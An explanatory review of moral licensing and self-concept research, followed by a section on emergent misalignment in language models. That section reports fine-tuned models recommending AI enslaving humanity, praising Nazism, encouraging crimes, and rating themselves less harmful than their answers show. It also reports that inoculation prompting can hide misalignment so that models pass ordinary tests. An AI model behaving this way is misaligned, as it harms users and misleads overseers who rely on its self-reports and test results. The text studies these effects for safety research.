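Reviews of environmental behavior suggest that whether one green act leads to another depends on what researchers measure. An influential 2014 review by Heather Truelove and colleagues argued that a green act should encourage another when people connect it with their identity, and discourage another when they did it to relieve guilt. Later meta-analyses by Maki and colleagues (2019) and Geiger and colleagues (2021) found that one green act slightly strengthened people's intentions to do others, but had little or no effect on what they did. Maki and colleagues also found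 little effect on support for environmental policies.

Intending to do more takes no effort, so studies that measure only intentions probably exaggerate how much one green act leads to another. The difficulty of the acts may also matter. *Rationalizing Inconsistent Consumer Behavior* (Dreijerink, Handgraaf and Antonides, 2021) reports a meta-analytic finding that easy first acts produced more spillover in both directions than moderately difficult ones. No study in that analysis began with a very difficult act, so the analysis can't test whether a sacrifice leads to consistency.

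*Compensatory and Catalyzing Beliefs* (Capstick, Whitmarsh and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 6,969 people in Brazil, China, Denmark, India, Poland, South Africa and the United Kingdom about how they think doing one green thing affects what they do next. About 26 percent agreed that doing some things that are good for the environment allows them to do others that are less so; agreement ranged from 15 percent in Denmark to 42 percent in India. 77 percent agreed that doing something green makes them want to do similar things. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the second statement is more flattering to agree with.

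People who believed more strongly in compensation reported less consistent behavior, with more public action, such as protests and petitions, but less care about saving resources at home. This could be licensing, with public action excusing waste at home, or it could come from careless answers. Protests were rare and turning off lights was very common, so someone who answered at random would seem to do more of the first and less of the second than most people. They would also agree more with the unpopular statements about compensation. Because the survey relied entirely on self-reports, it can't rule this out.

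People who believe in compensation may not act on it, and people may also be licensed without noticing. When Dreijerink and colleagues interviewed 26 people in the Netherlands, some could give examples of licensing from their own lives, but most thought it was irrational. They generally seemed unaware of any connection between one green act and the next, and were satisfied with what they did for the environment. They tended to explain not doing more by the effort involved. Some of what looks like licensing in everyday life may therefore just be people skipping the things that take more effort.

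## Whether one act changes how people see themselves

Theories that explain licensing or consistency through the self-concept require that an act changes the self-concept and that the self-concept then affects the next act. Most experiments measure only the two acts and assume that the self-concept connects them. Keller and Szakál (2025), in *The positive effect of moral self-concept on fraudulent behavior*, note that few studies have measured the moral self-concept directly, and that even fewer have tried to change it using random assignment.

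### How far one deed moves the moral self-image

*The Moral Self-Image Scale* (Jordan, Leliveld and Tenbrunsel, 2015) presents a questionnaire designed for the first link. People rate themselves on nine traits, such as caring, fair and honest. For caring, a rating of 1 means much less caring than the person they want to be, and 9 means much more. The score measures how far people think they are from their own ideal, which is close to what the moral credits theory means by being above or below a comfortable level. Business students in the Netherlands averaged about 5.06, so they thought they were roughly as good as they wanted to be.

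In two American samples of about 500 people each, the score was almost unrelated to how important people considered moral traits, so a high score doesn't mean that someone cares a lot about morality. Scores were slightly higher among people who readily excuse wrongdoing (r = 0.15).

To see whether the score responds to events, Jordan and colleagues had 107 students fill in the questionnaire at least 15 hours before coming to the laboratory. There the students recalled helping someone, harming someone or going to the grocery store, and then filled it in again. In a similar experiment, 115 students took a fake personality test and received results on how close they were to their moral ideal.

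| What happened in the laboratory | Average change in moral self-image |
|---|---|
| Recalled helping someone | +0.11 |
| Recalled a trip to the grocery store | −0.02 |
| Recalled harming someone | −0.21 |
| Learned they had met their moral ideal | +0.11 |
| Learned they had almost met it | −0.07 |
| Learned they were a ways away from it | −0.18 |

These changes are in the expected directions but small. The standard deviation of students' scores was about 0.75. Compared with the grocery store group, recalling a good deed raised self-image by about 0.17 standard deviations, and recalling a bad deed lowered it by about 0.25. The good-deed and bad-deed groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the grocery store group. With about 36 students per group, the study had little chance of detecting such small differences.

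It's also unclear whether the change was specifically moral. The students rated themselves on nonmoral traits too, such as sporty and organized. Those who had recalled a good deed raised these ratings by 0.24 points, compared with 0.14 in the grocery store group, a gap nearly as large as the one for moral traits. Neither gap is reliable, but remembering a good deed may just make people a little more pleased with themselves. Jordan and colleagues found no change in self-esteem, which counts against this. However, they always asked about moral traits first, and they acknowledge that this order may have made them more likely to find a change in those traits.

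These experiments don't show how long the change lasts, because the students rated themselves only once after the recall task. The students also didn't do anything good or bad in the laboratory. Later users of the scale have tended to take for granted its central idea, that events change moral self-image. For example, *How relevant for you is to be a moral person*, a Polish study of moral identity, describes moral self-image as something that events are assumed to change.

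### Why a mediation test doesn't identify the cause

Researchers often try to connect the two links with a mediation analysis. In the third experiment of *Rules or Consequences?*, Cornelissen and colleagues asked students to recall a deed that had helped or harmed someone, then measured their moral self-image with this scale. Differences in self-image statistically accounted for how much the students then cheated. The editorial *Dishonest Behavior, from Theory to Practice* describes a study by Ding and colleagues in which guilt mediated the link between an immoral act and an attempt to make up for it.

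In a mediation analysis, researchers first estimate how much the act changes a middle variable, such as self-image. They then estimate how strongly that variable predicts the target behavior among people who had the same first task. Multiplying the two estimates gives the "indirect effect", the part of the total effect that supposedly passes through that variable.

Random assignment supports a causal conclusion only about the first step, from the act to self-image. Researchers don't assign people a high or low self-image, so those who have a high one may differ in other ways that affect their behavior.

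Suppose that recalling a good deed improves people's mood by half a point, and that each point of mood adds one point to their self-image and one point to their donations. Self-image has no effect on donations. Suppose also that mood and everything else that affects self-image vary equally between people. Within each group, people whose self-image is one point higher will then donate half a point more on average, because they tend to be in a better mood. The recall task raises self-image by half a point, so a mediation analysis would estimate an indirect effect of 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. It would wrongly attribute half of the total effect of 0.5 to self-image.

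A larger sample would only make the wrong answer more precise. Measuring mood would solve the problem in this example, but a real experiment may have other influences that nobody has thought to measure.

### Identity and guilt pulling in opposite directions

The same difficulty affects an attractive explanation of why so many studies find no overall effect. Truelove, Carrico and colleagues (2021) built on Truelove's earlier review in *Identity and Guilt as Mediators of Pro-environmental Spillover*, proposing that a reminder of green behavior strengthens people's identity as environmentalists but relieves their guilt, and that these opposing influences could cancel out.

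The researchers tested this with 377 people online and 172 students. Some participants described green things they regularly did, such as recycling, and then read that they cared deeply about the environment. Others described harmful habits, such as commuting by car, and read that they were very damaging to the environment. A control group did neither. Everyone could then spend about a minute alphabetizing a mailing list for an environmental organization.

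In the online study, the green group identified more strongly as environmentalists than the harmful group and felt less guilty. Both identity and guilt predicted helping, so the indirect effects had opposite signs, and the groups did not differ reliably in how often they helped. These results seemed to fit the idea that a green act encourages later helping by strengthening identity and discourages it by reducing guilt.

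Compared with the control group, though, the green reminder raised environmental identity only marginally in the first study and not at all in the second. This is weak evidence for the first link, especially since participants had been told outright that they cared about the environment. The reduction in guilt didn't reappear in the second study either.

The evidence for the second link, from identity to behavior, is even weaker. Committed environmentalists are more likely to call themselves environmentalists and more likely to help an environmental organization, whatever an experimenter has just told them, so the analysis would find a path through identity even if changing someone's identity had no effect on their behavior. The two influences may have canceled out, or neither may have existed.

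The second study is also one of the few to measure identity before and after a real act. Students rated their environmental identity before and after deciding whether to help, and 43 percent helped. The average was 4.93 before and 4.90 after, and the two sets of ratings were very strongly correlated (above 0.84). Identity may still have risen among those who helped and fallen among those who refused. Students who helped did have a stronger environmental identity afterward, but Truelove and colleagues used the later ratings in place of the earlier ones in that analysis, so these students may have had a stronger identity all along.

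### Reminding people that they have cheated

Keller and Szakál's experiment is the largest to measure both the moral self-concept and a behavior that follows it. They randomly divided 2,194 Hungarian university students into two groups. One group first answered four questions about common kinds of dishonesty, such as cheating for better grades, and rated how ethical their own conduct had been. All the students then rated their own honesty from 0 to 10, rolled a virtual die ten times and reported the results. Higher totals gave them a better chance of winning a gift voucher.

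The reminder lowered self-rated honesty by half a point, or 0.36 standard deviations. This is strong evidence that the questions affected the answers, but it may be weaker evidence that self-concept changed. A student who has just admitted to cheating on exams would find it hard to claim to be extremely honest on the next line, even if their private opinion of themselves hasn't changed.

The reminded students also cheated slightly less. Honest reports would average 35. The control group averaged 37.1 and the reminded group 36.4. After adjustment for the students' backgrounds, the difference was 0.78 (p = .046), though the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 1.5. This is compensation by refraining from a bad act. Ferguson and colleagues had found no reliable evidence of it in their much smaller collection of such studies.

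To avoid the problem with mediation, Keller and Szakál used the random reminder as an instrumental variable, which let them isolate changes in self-concept that don't come from existing differences between students. They estimated that each additional point of self-rated honesty increases the reported total by 1.55, and concluded that the lower self-concept had caused the drop in cheating.

The reminder changed cheating by 0.78 and self-rated honesty by 0.50, and dividing the first by the second gives about 1.55. This calculation assumes that the reminder affected cheating only through the self-concept, so it can't confirm that the self-concept was the cause. Four questions about cheating might also make students feel guilty, bring rules about honesty to mind, or lead them to suspect that the die task is a test. Each of these could reduce cheating without changing how honest students think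 they are.

### Good deeds that somebody notices

An act may change how people see themselves only if somebody else sees it. This idea comes from self-completion theory, which holds that people build an identity through acts that express it, and that these acts count only when others acknowledge them. Like the reputation theory, it predicts licensing in front of an audience, but it holds that people relax because the audience's acknowledgment makes their good deed count toward their identity, rather than because they expect the audience to excuse them.

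Susewind and Walkowitz (2020), in *Symbolic Moral Self-Completion*, tested this in two laboratory experiments. In the second, 124 people chose between keeping €5.10 and keeping €4.90 with another €2 going to UNICEF. About 96 percent chose the donation. The experimenter came over and wrote down some participants' choices, while the other participants sealed theirs in an envelope and dropped it into a box. The experimenter later asked everyone to help prepare another study by solving number puzzles without pay.

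People solved an average of 21.5 puzzles if the experimenter had recorded their choice and 29.1 if they had used the envelope (p = .044). The first experiment found a similar difference among students who had endorsed ideas for helping other students. They solved an average of 6.7 puzzles when the experimenter read their choices aloud and 11.3 when nobody saw them (p = .05). The pattern reversed among students who had endorsed ideas for their own benefit, but only marginally.

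Both p-values are close to the significance cutoff. Neither experiment included a neutral first task, so we can't tell whether recognition licensed people to help less or a lack of recognition led them to help more. The results also don't show that the self-concept was involved. In the second experiment, the researchers asked people how much progress they had made on goals such as being helpful, but reported only the average for both groups together, so we can't tell whether people felt they had made more progress when somebody had noticed.

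Susewind and Walkowitz rightly point out that the first experimenter in Monin and Miller's two-experimenter study had seen the good act. The result therefore showed only that a good act can license a worse one without the same person seeing both. The study didn't test whether a good act that nobody sees can do so.

### Changing the label instead of the act

Researchers can study the second link more directly by leaving out the first act and changing how people think about themselves. The best-known attempts did this by replacing a verb with a noun. In *Motivating Voter Turnout by Invoking the Self* (2011), Christopher Bryan and colleagues gave people a short survey just before an election. Some people answered questions about how important it was to "be a voter", and others about how important it was "to vote". In two elections, turnout was 11 to 14 percentage points higher among people who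 had read the noun. In 2013, Bryan, Gabrielle Adams and Benoît Monin reported a similar result for honesty. People claimed less money they weren't entitled to when the instructions said "don't be a cheater" than when they said "don't cheat".

An increase of 11 points from one word would be remarkable, since campaigns spend heavily for much smaller gains. Alan Gerber and colleagues repeated the voting study in a large field experiment in 2016 and found almost no difference between the noun and the verb. A short, ordinary reminder to vote seemed to work better than either.

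Bryan and colleagues objected that the replication took place during low-profile primaries, in which being a voter might not seem worth much. Gerber's team repeated the test in more prominent elections and still found no effect. In 2019, Bryan and two other colleagues reanalyzed the new data and argued that the team's analytic choices had hidden a real effect. The dispute is hard to settle, but an effect that depends on such choices is probably smaller than the original one.

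Even a reliable effect would only partly support the second link. "Don't be a cheater" warns people that cheating would make them cheaters, without first convincing them that they are honest and letting them act on that belief. People who respond to the warning choose an act for what it would reveal about them, as in the self-signaling models.

### Moral reminders and cheating

In 2008, Nina Mazar, On Amir and Dan Ariely proposed that people cheat only as much as they can while still thinking of themselves as honest. If so, reminding people of moral standards should reduce cheating, because it makes even minor cheating harder to overlook. They had 229 people recall either the Ten Commandments or ten books from high school, and then search grids of numbers for pairs that added up to 10. Among participants who kept their worksheets, and so could exaggerate their scores, those who had recalled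 books claimed to have solved an average of 4.22 grids, compared with 2.77 for those who had recalled the commandments. Participants who had to hand in their worksheets solved about 3.1 whichever list they had recalled, so the reminder appeared to eliminate cheating.

Verschuere, Meijer and colleagues (2018), in *Registered Replication Report on Mazar, Amir, and Ariely (2008)*, repeated the experiment using a plan that the original team had approved. The main analysis covered 4,674 students in 19 laboratories. Students who could cheat claimed 0.11 more grids after recalling the commandments than after recalling books, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.09 fewer to 0.31 more. In the original experiment, those who recalled the commandments claimed 1.45 fewer. No laboratory found a statistically significant reduction in cheating, and the result didn't depend reliably on how religious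 the students were.

The replication is very strong evidence against the original finding, but weaker evidence against the theory, because there was hardly any cheating to reduce. Among students who had recalled books, those who could cheat claimed only 0.15 more grids than those who couldn't, compared with 1.16 more in the original. The incentive may have been too weak, since only two randomly chosen participants were to be paid for their scores. A better test of the theory would use a task on which people cheat a lot.

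The original experiment also provided little evidence about the self-concept. Jordan and colleagues report that Mazar's team asked participants how moral they considered themselves and found no effects on their answers.

### Arguing freely for something one opposes

Self-perception theory and cognitive dissonance theory imply that students who freely argue for higher tuition fees should come to favor them more than students who do so under orders. Psychologists have tested this for decades with a procedure called induced compliance, which grew out of Festinger and Carlsmith's experiment with the boring tasks. Later researchers mostly varied how much choice people had instead of how much they were paid.

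Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, recruited 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based their study on a 1983 experiment that had ten people per group and found an enormous effect (d = 2.40). Experimenters asked most of the students to write arguments for a policy they were likely to oppose, usually a rise in tuition fees. They told some of these students to begin, but reminded others that writing the arguments was completely up to them and asked for their consent. A third group freely chose to write about a neutral topic.

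Students who received the reminder felt much freer to refuse (6.50 compared with 4.44 on a nine-point scale), but it made no difference to their opinions. On another nine-point scale, support for the policy averaged 2.60 among students who had a choice and 2.66 among those who didn't (d = −0.03, with an interval from −0.10 to 0.04). Based on the meta-analyses, researchers had expected an effect of 0.5 to 0.8.

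Students who argued for the policy opposed it less afterward than students who wrote about the neutral topic, whether or not they had a choice. What people do can therefore influence what they think, but the results did not support the theories' explanation for this. Perhaps the students had thought of some good arguments, which would change their view of tuition fees without changing their view of themselves.

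Critics replied that the students without a choice still felt moderately free, so they may have experienced dissonance too. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) agrees that these students felt freer than those in most earlier studies. But in nine earlier studies, the group without a choice felt even freer, and the researchers still interpreted the results as support for dissonance theory.

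Other critics reanalyzed the data and found that students who felt freer changed their opinions more after arguing for the policy. This finding has the same weakness as a mediation analysis, because nobody assigned students to feel free. Sleegers and colleagues suggest that students with strong opinions may have felt less free while writing and also been harder to persuade. They don't claim to have disproved dissonance theory, which also rests on other kinds of experiment. But none of the about 100 earlier induced-compliance studies they list had registered its plan in advance, and most had fewer than 25 people per group.

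### What a stable moral identity implies for one act

Moral identity seems much harder to change than moral self-image. Karl Aquino and Americus Reed, who developed the standard questionnaire for measuring it, expected it to be relatively stable over time. Recalling a good or bad deed didn't change it in Jordan and colleagues' experiment. In their experiment with the fake personality test, however, students placed more importance on moral traits when told they had almost reached their ideal than when told they had reached it. The researchers had not predicted this difference, and it didn't recur.

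Moral identity also predicts behavior only modestly. Steven Hertz and Tobias Krettenauer combined 111 studies in a 2016 meta-analysis and found an average correlation of about 0.22 between moral identity and moral behavior. Moral identity therefore accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in how morally people behave.

The multiplication from Maria's example gives a rough estimate of how much one act could change the next. Recalling a deed changed moral self-image by about 0.17 to 0.25 standard deviations. If moral self-image affected behavior as strongly as moral identity correlates with behavior, the next act would change by about 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would take roughly 6,300 people per group.

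The estimate is crude because it combines two different measures and treats a correlation as entirely causal. A real sacrifice might also change people more than a memory does. Narrower beliefs could matter more, since "I'm someone who supports this charity" probably predicts the next donation to it better than "I'm a moral person" does. But it's hard to see how one small deed could produce the effects of 0.5 or more in the early experiments by changing people's view of how moral they are. If a single act has such a large effect, it probably works mainly in some other way, such as through guilt or concern about an audience.

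## How narrow training changes a language model's persona

A single deed seems to change how people see themselves only slightly. Training a language model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can change its conduct much more. Many researchers explain this by proposing that the model plays a character, called a persona, which resembles a self-concept, and that the training changes which character it plays.

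Developers first train a language model to predict text. In this stage, called pre-training, they run the model on a large collection of books, news articles, computer code and web pages, and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it is good at predicting what comes next. Stories and arguments are hard to predict without some representation of the people in them, including what they know and want. A persona is a character, with traits and dispositions, that the model can simulate.

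After pre-training, a model can continue a quarrel just as well as a conversation between a user and a helpful assistant. Developers therefore train it further on conversations in which the assistant replies the way they want, a stage called post-training. The result is a chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude. Companies and researchers can then fine-tune the chatbot by training it on a smaller set of examples they choose. Someone who fine-tunes a model to write a certain kind of code would normally expect only its code to change.

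### Emergent misalignment

That expectation failed in an experiment first reported in February 2025 and later published in Nature as *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 coding requests. Every reply was code with an undisclosed security flaw. Afterward the model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as intended. It also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Some answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, praised Nazi ideology or encouraged crimes. The researchers call this emergent misalignment.

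The researchers measured misalignment with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A separate copy of GPT-4o rated how harmful each answer was, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, compared with 0 percent for the original. The rate was about 50 percent for the newer GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

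The eight questions were a favorable selection. On 48 questions the team had registered in advance, the rate was 6 percent, as Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*. Even on the eight, most of GPT-4o's answers were acceptable.

Betley and colleagues also trained several comparison models. One learned from secure code and did not become misaligned. Another learned from the same insecure code, but the users had asked for it, for example to teach a class on computer security. The broad misalignment largely disappeared. Since the replies were the same, flawed code alone can't cause the effect. The researchers suggest that the effect depends on the assistant's apparent intent.

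A third comparison tested whether the training had only weakened the model's safeguards. The researchers fine-tuned a model to stop refusing harmful requests. It complied with them but did not become broadly malicious, whereas the insecure-code models usually still refused such requests. A model that had never gone through post-training also became misaligned, so the effect doesn't depend on damage to safety training. That last test is harder to interpret than the others because the researchers had to embed their questions in code for a web application, which made them resemble the training data.

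Training data other than code can also produce the effect. Betley and colleagues produced it with lists of numbers that have unpleasant associations, such as 666 and 911. Other teams have produced it with bad advice about medicine, investing, extreme sports, law and car maintenance.

### The persona selection model

Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Christopher Olah of Anthropic give the fullest statement of the persona explanation in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), though they credit the basic idea to earlier writers. In their account, a model learns to play many characters during pre-training, and post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. To predict how training on a particular reply will change the model, they ask what sort of character would give that reply to that request. The training should make the Assistant more like that character.

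A malicious or sarcastic character is more likely than a competent, ethical assistant to slip security flaws into a stranger's code. Such a character would also give alarming answers about ruling the world.

Bayes' rule, which described Maria's beliefs about herself, can also show why the user's request matters. Suppose, with invented figures, that the odds that the Assistant is malicious start at 1 to 999, and that a malicious character is ten times as likely as an honest one to supply flawed code that nobody requested. Each example of such code multiplies the odds by ten, so they are about even after three examples and about 1,000 to 1 after six. If the user asked for flawed code, both characters are about equally likely to provide it. If they are exactly equally likely, the odds are still 1 to 999 after 6,000 examples.

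Real models don't change this neatly. On these figures, the update would be almost complete long before the 6,000th example, yet four-fifths of GPT-4o's answers to the eight questions were not misaligned. Marks and colleagues judge the idea that fine-tuning works just like updating on evidence to be somewhat too strong. The rule is more useful for predicting the direction of a change than its size.

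Some of their other examples involve no harm. Researchers trained one model to use archaic names for birds, and it then stated that the United States has 38 states. The only connection between the two is that someone living in the 19th century would say both. Loss of safeguards can't explain this result, so it is some of the better evidence for the persona account.

The account also explains inoculation prompting, in which developers add a request for the unwanted behavior to the training prompts. The model still learns from the same replies, but they reveal less about the Assistant's character when the prompt asks for them. Marks and colleagues compare this to the difference between praising a child for bullying, which teaches the child to bully, and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child to act.

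Inoculation prompting may hide misalignment instead of preventing it. *Knowingly Wrong* (November 2026), a paper on training models against their own beliefs, describes an experiment in which Dubiński and colleagues tested this method and two other remedies. The models passed general tests afterward but were still misaligned on prompts that resembled the training data. Passing tests made of ordinary questions is therefore weak evidence that the Assistant's character hasn't changed.

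This finding also supports a simpler explanation of the original control. In the *Peer Review File* for the Nature article, one referee objects to the talk of perceived intent and learned personas, and suggests that a phrase about teaching a class may just be a strong, harmless cue that overrides the broader effect. The test questions contained no such phrase, so the cue would have to work during training. This could happen if the model learned to write flawed code only when the cue was present. The bad behavior would then reappear only when the cue did, much as Dubiński and colleagues found. The control fits both explanations, so choosing between them requires evidence from inside the models.

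### Persona features

OpenAI researchers looked for such evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). As a language model processes text, it computes lists of numbers called activations. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations down into simpler components called features, many of which correspond to a recognizable concept. They built it from GPT-4o's activations on pre-training text so that it would pick up concepts the model had learned during pre-training.

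They then compared activations before and after fine-tuning on incorrect advice or insecure code. From 2.1 million features, they chose 1,000 whose activity had increased and tested each by adding it to the original model's activations. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment is most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so the team named it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. Because the researchers changed the feature themselves, this is much stronger evidence than a correlation that the feature affects misalignment.

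Fine-tuning seems to strengthen a mixture of characters rather than a single villainous one. Many of the ten most influential features involve sarcasm or fiction. Adding the toxic persona feature led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, while adding a sarcasm feature did lead to errors. The fine-tuned models' misbehavior did not match the pattern for any one feature.

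In another experiment, Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for incorrect answers without showing it any examples of them. This model also became misaligned, and it sometimes mentioned a "bad boy persona" in its written reasoning. A reward is a single number and contains far less information than a full reply, so the team takes the result as a sign that the model already had some representation of a misaligned character, which the reward only had to strengthen.

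The change was easy to reverse. After further training on about 120 examples of secure code, the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers 0.1 percent of the time. A similar amount of correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced the rate to 0.5 percent. The persona account predicts this, since good replies are also evidence of character. But the model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice may have suppressed the broad effect without undoing what the model first learned from the insecure code.

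### Is the breadth a by-product of training?

A rival explanation is that broad misalignment is the sum of many side effects of fine-tuning. Fine-tuning changes many weights at once, and each weight helps to produce many kinds of behavior, so the changes that teach a model to give bad medical advice may also alter its answers about politics or money. Nadaf calls this the accumulation account and contrasts it with the inference account, in which the model treats bad examples as evidence about the character who is writing.

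Nadaf tested the two accounts on Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small model from Alibaba. Before any harmful training, the model processed the same responses twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with one describing the speaker as careful, so any difference in the activations had to come from the description. The main directions of this difference form a subspace, a small part of the 5,120-dimensional space of activations. Nadaf repeated the procedure in four unrelated domains, including medicine and code. The four subspaces overlapped by 51 percent on average, compared with less than 0.1 percent for random subspaces.

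Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing this subspace from its activations, so that the model could not represent the difference between a reckless speaker and a careful one. In a separate test, Nadaf left the activations alone and removed the same subspace from the weight gradient, which determines how training changes each weight.

| Procedure | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
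| Ordinary fine-tuning on bad advice | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace removed from activations during training | 0.0% |
| Random subspace of the same size removed instead | 27.5% |
| Unfiltered fine-tuning, the control for the gradient test | 26.7% |
| Persona subspace removed from the weight gradient | 26.6% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added to activations | Up to 45.4% |

Blocking weight changes along these directions had no effect on broad misalignment, which should have fallen if it came from those changes accumulating. Keeping the persona out of the activations eliminated the misalignment. The last row is even harder to explain by accumulation alone, because the model gave misaligned answers without any change to its weights.

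The gradient test is less decisive than the nearly equal rates suggest. The weight changes that produce a representation don't have to lie along the directions in which that representation appears. Nadaf found that fine-tuning mostly changed the weights along other directions, so the test blocked only one way fine-tuning could produce the representation. When Nadaf instead kept only the changes along the persona subspace, the model still gave misaligned answers 11.5 percent of the time. The experiment therefore counts against one version of the accumulation account but doesn't rule out the others.

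The activation result has a more serious weakness. Removing the subspace also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice, and Nadaf's score for how well it had learned this narrow task fell from 0.902 to 0. It isn't surprising that a model that never learned the narrow task didn't become broadly misaligned. The procedure may have removed something specific to broad misalignment, or it may have left the model unable to play a bad character of any kind.

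The timing of the removal also matters, because when Nadaf removed the subspace from a model that was already misaligned, only about a third of the misalignment disappeared. The subspace came from a model that had been through post-training, so the study can't show that the persona dates from pre-training.

Nadaf also tried to replicate the well-known control result and could not. The Qwen model gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time after training on insecure code and 4.5 to 8.0 percent of the time after training on the same code with an educational purpose, the opposite of the expected pattern. A more sensitive measure, based on the probabilities the model assigned to good and bad answers, showed a small difference in the expected direction at the first step of training. Nadaf concludes that the evidence favors the inference account, but that a general drift also occurs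 under any fine-tuning, harmful or not.

### How fine-tuned models describe themselves

A model that acquires a malicious persona in training might also describe itself as malicious. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) tested this in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either wrong answers to trivia questions or insecure code, and later retrained them on correct versions. At each stage, the models rated themselves on scales such as good or evil and honest or dishonest.

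On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is fully misaligned, the average self-rating was 0.04 at the start, 0.53 after the harmful training and 0.19 after the retraining. Across 15 models, self-ratings and measured harmfulness were strongly correlated (0.79), but they matched less closely after retraining. Models of the two smaller sizes went back to rating themselves as much less harmful, but their answers remained more harmful than those ratings suggested.

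A few months later, *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko, 2026) reported a sharper mismatch. The researchers fine-tuned a larger Qwen model on six kinds of harmful data. They showed each resulting model descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and one clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled more. Models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned system 96 to 100 percent of the time, while those trained on insecure code, bad legal advice or bad security advice always chose the aligned one.

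The models in the second group also gave harmful answers. The researchers put 350 questions to each model ten times and counted only the most harmful answer to each question. The legal model gave harmful answers to 92 percent of the questions and the security model to 97 percent, as many as the models that called themselves misaligned. The second group also tended not to identify their worst answers as their own. When the insecure-code model had to pick its own answer from a pair, it chose correctly 97 percent of the time if the answer was harmless and 14 percent of the time if it was very harmful.

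The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the first, models trained on insecure code gave themselves an average rating of 0.36. In the second, the models that chose the aligned description rated themselves between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. Both studies therefore found a partial shift after training on insecure code. A choice between only two descriptions hides this shift, because a model that is somewhat closer to the aligned description will choose that description every time.

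Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some training data strengthen the traits behind harmful behavior without strengthening those behind self-description. In a preliminary analysis, they found that the two sets of traits correspond to nearly independent directions in the model's activations. They also point out that a model can call itself harmful without insight into its own workings, since a malicious character might say that.

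The persona account can explain a model admitting that it is misaligned, if its character is openly malicious, or denying it, if its character is deceptive. Self-reports therefore can't show that the account is wrong unless researchers predict in advance which training data will produce which character.

### Do the characters stay distinct?

Persona selection implies that training changes only which character the model plays by default and leaves its repertoire of characters intact. Costa and Vicente (2026) argue in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* that the repertoire itself deteriorates. They had models from four families play 100 people, such as a tour guide specializing in Himalayan plants, and answer 30 questions about moral values on a scale from 0 to 5. Each model answered every question ten times in each role.

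After training on insecure code, the models gave cruder answers. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 73 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent before the training. Answers in the same role also became less consistent. A general loss of ability doesn't seem to be the reason, because the models' scores on a broad knowledge test did not fall detectably.

However, harmless training had much of the same effect. After training on secure code, GPT-4o chose the extremes 48 percent of the time. The measure of consistency fell by 60 percent on average across the four families, compared with 75 percent after insecure code. The effect specific to harmful data is the gap between these two averages. It appears in every family but is much smaller than the full change after insecure code.

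Costa and Vicente also compared misaligned models with original models told to play a toxic character. The toxic characters placed little value on care and fairness, but most of the misaligned models, answering without a role, rated nearly all moral values highly. This is hard to explain if training simply selected a toxic persona like those the researchers tested. Costa and Vicente think the Assistant may become darker while the boundaries between characters also blur.

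### The case against personas

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) challenges the persona account most directly. It argues that misalignment spreads to new prompts according to how closely they resemble the training data, and that describing the model as an evil character adds nothing to the explanation. The researchers used the original model's activations to measure how far each of 822 human-written chatbot prompts was from the training data. After fine-tuning, the nearest prompts drew the most harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

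They present three further findings against personas:

- Rewriting the training examples in a different format, such as turning medical advice into computer code, cut the rate of misaligned answers by about half on average, although the content stayed the same.
- The internal direction associated with misalignment differed between datasets. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were very similar (0.77, where 1 is identical), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04).
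- When the researchers instead told a model to act as an evil character, its harmfulness did not depend on distance from the training data.

The second finding limits what Nadaf's study can show. Nadaf reported that separately trained models shifted in nearly the same direction, but those models had learned from bad medical, financial and sports advice. Li and colleagues would expect these datasets to produce similar shifts because they share a format.

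The main correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, averaged them in groups of up to 20, and reported the layer of the model that gave the best result. Averaging removes much of the noise, so distance would predict the answer to a single prompt less well. In three of the four datasets, prompts closer to the training data were also more open-ended, which gives a model more room to say something harmful. The insecure-code data showed the same pattern without this problem.

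A supporter of the persona account could accept most of these results. An instruction to be evil applies to every question, so there is no reason for its effect to fade as questions become less like the training data. Fine-tuning on medical questions may instead teach a model what the Assistant is like when people ask for advice. Betley and colleagues had already found that misalignment was stronger when the questions resembled the training data in format. But this reply weakens the account, because the more a persona depends on the form of the question, the less it adds to the observation that models behave similarly on similar prompts.

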